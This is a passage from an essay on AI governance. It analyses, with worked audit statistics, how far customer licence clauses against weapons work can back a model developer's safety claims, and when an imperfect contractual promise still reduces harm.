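If a share *p* of all customers is in breach, the chance that a randomly chosen customer is honest is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 174 are honest is (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁴. The second chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.7 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the breach rate is no more than about 1.7 per cent.

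If a developer has 10,000 customers, about 170 of them could still be in breach under that bound. Lowering it to one customer in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean checks, so the developer would need more than 30,000 customers. A company that hosts its own model might manage that many checks if software can do most of the reviewing, but an inspectorate that has to fly officers to factories never could.

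Real checks miss some breaches. If they catch only half, the same 174 clean results allow a breach rate as high as 3.4 per cent. If dishonest customers can stage every check, as the Company-1 conspirators allegedly tried to do with dummy servers, the clean results put no limit on the breach rate.

The 1.7 per cent figure also applies only if the developer chose the customers at random, whereas export officials pick the buyers who look suspicious. A clean result among the developer's 174 most suspicious customers would be more reassuring than one from a random sample only if customers who look suspicious are more likely to break the rules. They may not be, because a competent weapons maker would take care to look ordinary. The developer could test whether they are by also checking some customers at random and comparing the results.

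A random sample also requires a list to draw from. The developer may have a list of its resellers, but it has no list of their customers' customers. For downloaded weights, it may not know who any of the users are. It could inspect companies that have announced products built on its model, but those are probably not the companies to worry about.

### A claim the evidence can support

The developer can rescue its safety argument by claiming less. If it hosts the model, it could write something like this, again with invented numbers:

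> Between January and June we reviewed 1,000 of our 50,000 accounts, chosen at random, and found no weapons work. In tests, our reviewers caught 80 per cent of the weapons projects we had planted. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.4 per cent of our accounts did weapons work in that period. We suspend an account within a day of finding a breach.

In this version, the evidence comes from the reviews rather than from customers' promises. The contract is still useful because it gives the provider the right to ask questions and suspend accounts. A sceptic could ask whether the planted projects were as well hidden as a real one would be, and whether the 1,000 reviews covered everyone who used those accounts or only the companies that owned them.

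The claim also reveals a problem that the original version hid, because 0.4 per cent of 50,000 accounts is 200 accounts. The developer now has to explain why the model would be acceptably safe even if that many customers did weapons work. It might show that the model offers little help beyond what a textbook does, or that the model refuses the most dangerous requests even from a determined user. That part of the argument needs evidence about the model, which the developer can test, rather than about its customers' honesty.

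For downloaded weights, the claim has to be narrower:

> Our licence forbids weapons work, and we can take legal action against companies that break it if we can identify them. We do not rely on the licence to stop anyone else. Weapons experts who were free to modify the model got no significant help from it.

The safety argument here depends almost entirely on the last sentence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* suggests that developers who can't detect breaches may try to "short-circuit" a model's performance in certain domains, making it bad at the forbidden task. If that works and users can't undo it, the developer needs the user's promise less. If the experts find that the modified model still helps with that task, the licence will not make it safe to release.

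### When an imperfect promise is good enough

One could fairly object that this standard is too high. Most customers are honest, and most harms do not call for a perfect barrier. Society uses speed limits even though many drivers break them. Mitchell makes the related point that a credible legal threat can deter people surprisingly well, at least those who could be found and held to account.

The objection holds for harms that build up from many small breaches. The BigScience licence requires people who publish text from the model to disclose that a machine wrote it. Suppose 500 of a developer's 10,000 customers would otherwise hide this, and 400 of them comply because of the licence. If the customers publish similar amounts, undisclosed text falls by about 80 per cent. The other 100 each do little damage, and a regulator or a newspaper can often correct it. Many of the 400 are probably ordinary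 companies that had not thought about disclosure until their lawyers read the terms. A flow-down clause suits them well because they also have names, assets and reputations.

This argument is weak when one breach could be catastrophic. Suppose ten customers would try to build a weapon of mass destruction, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the clause deters eight of them. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from 9.6 per cent to 2 per cent. That would be a large benefit for a few lines of text and a good reason to keep the clause, but a 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe is still far too high.

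Even that benefit depends on the clause deterring capable and incapable people equally. It probably doesn't, because somebody with the skill and money to build such a weapon is also likely to know how to hide behind a front company or download the weights anonymously. Suppose instead that the eight people the clause deters are amateurs, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the two who carry on are experts with a 4.5 per cent chance each. The clause then reduces the chance of a catastrophe only from 9.5 to 8.8 per cent.
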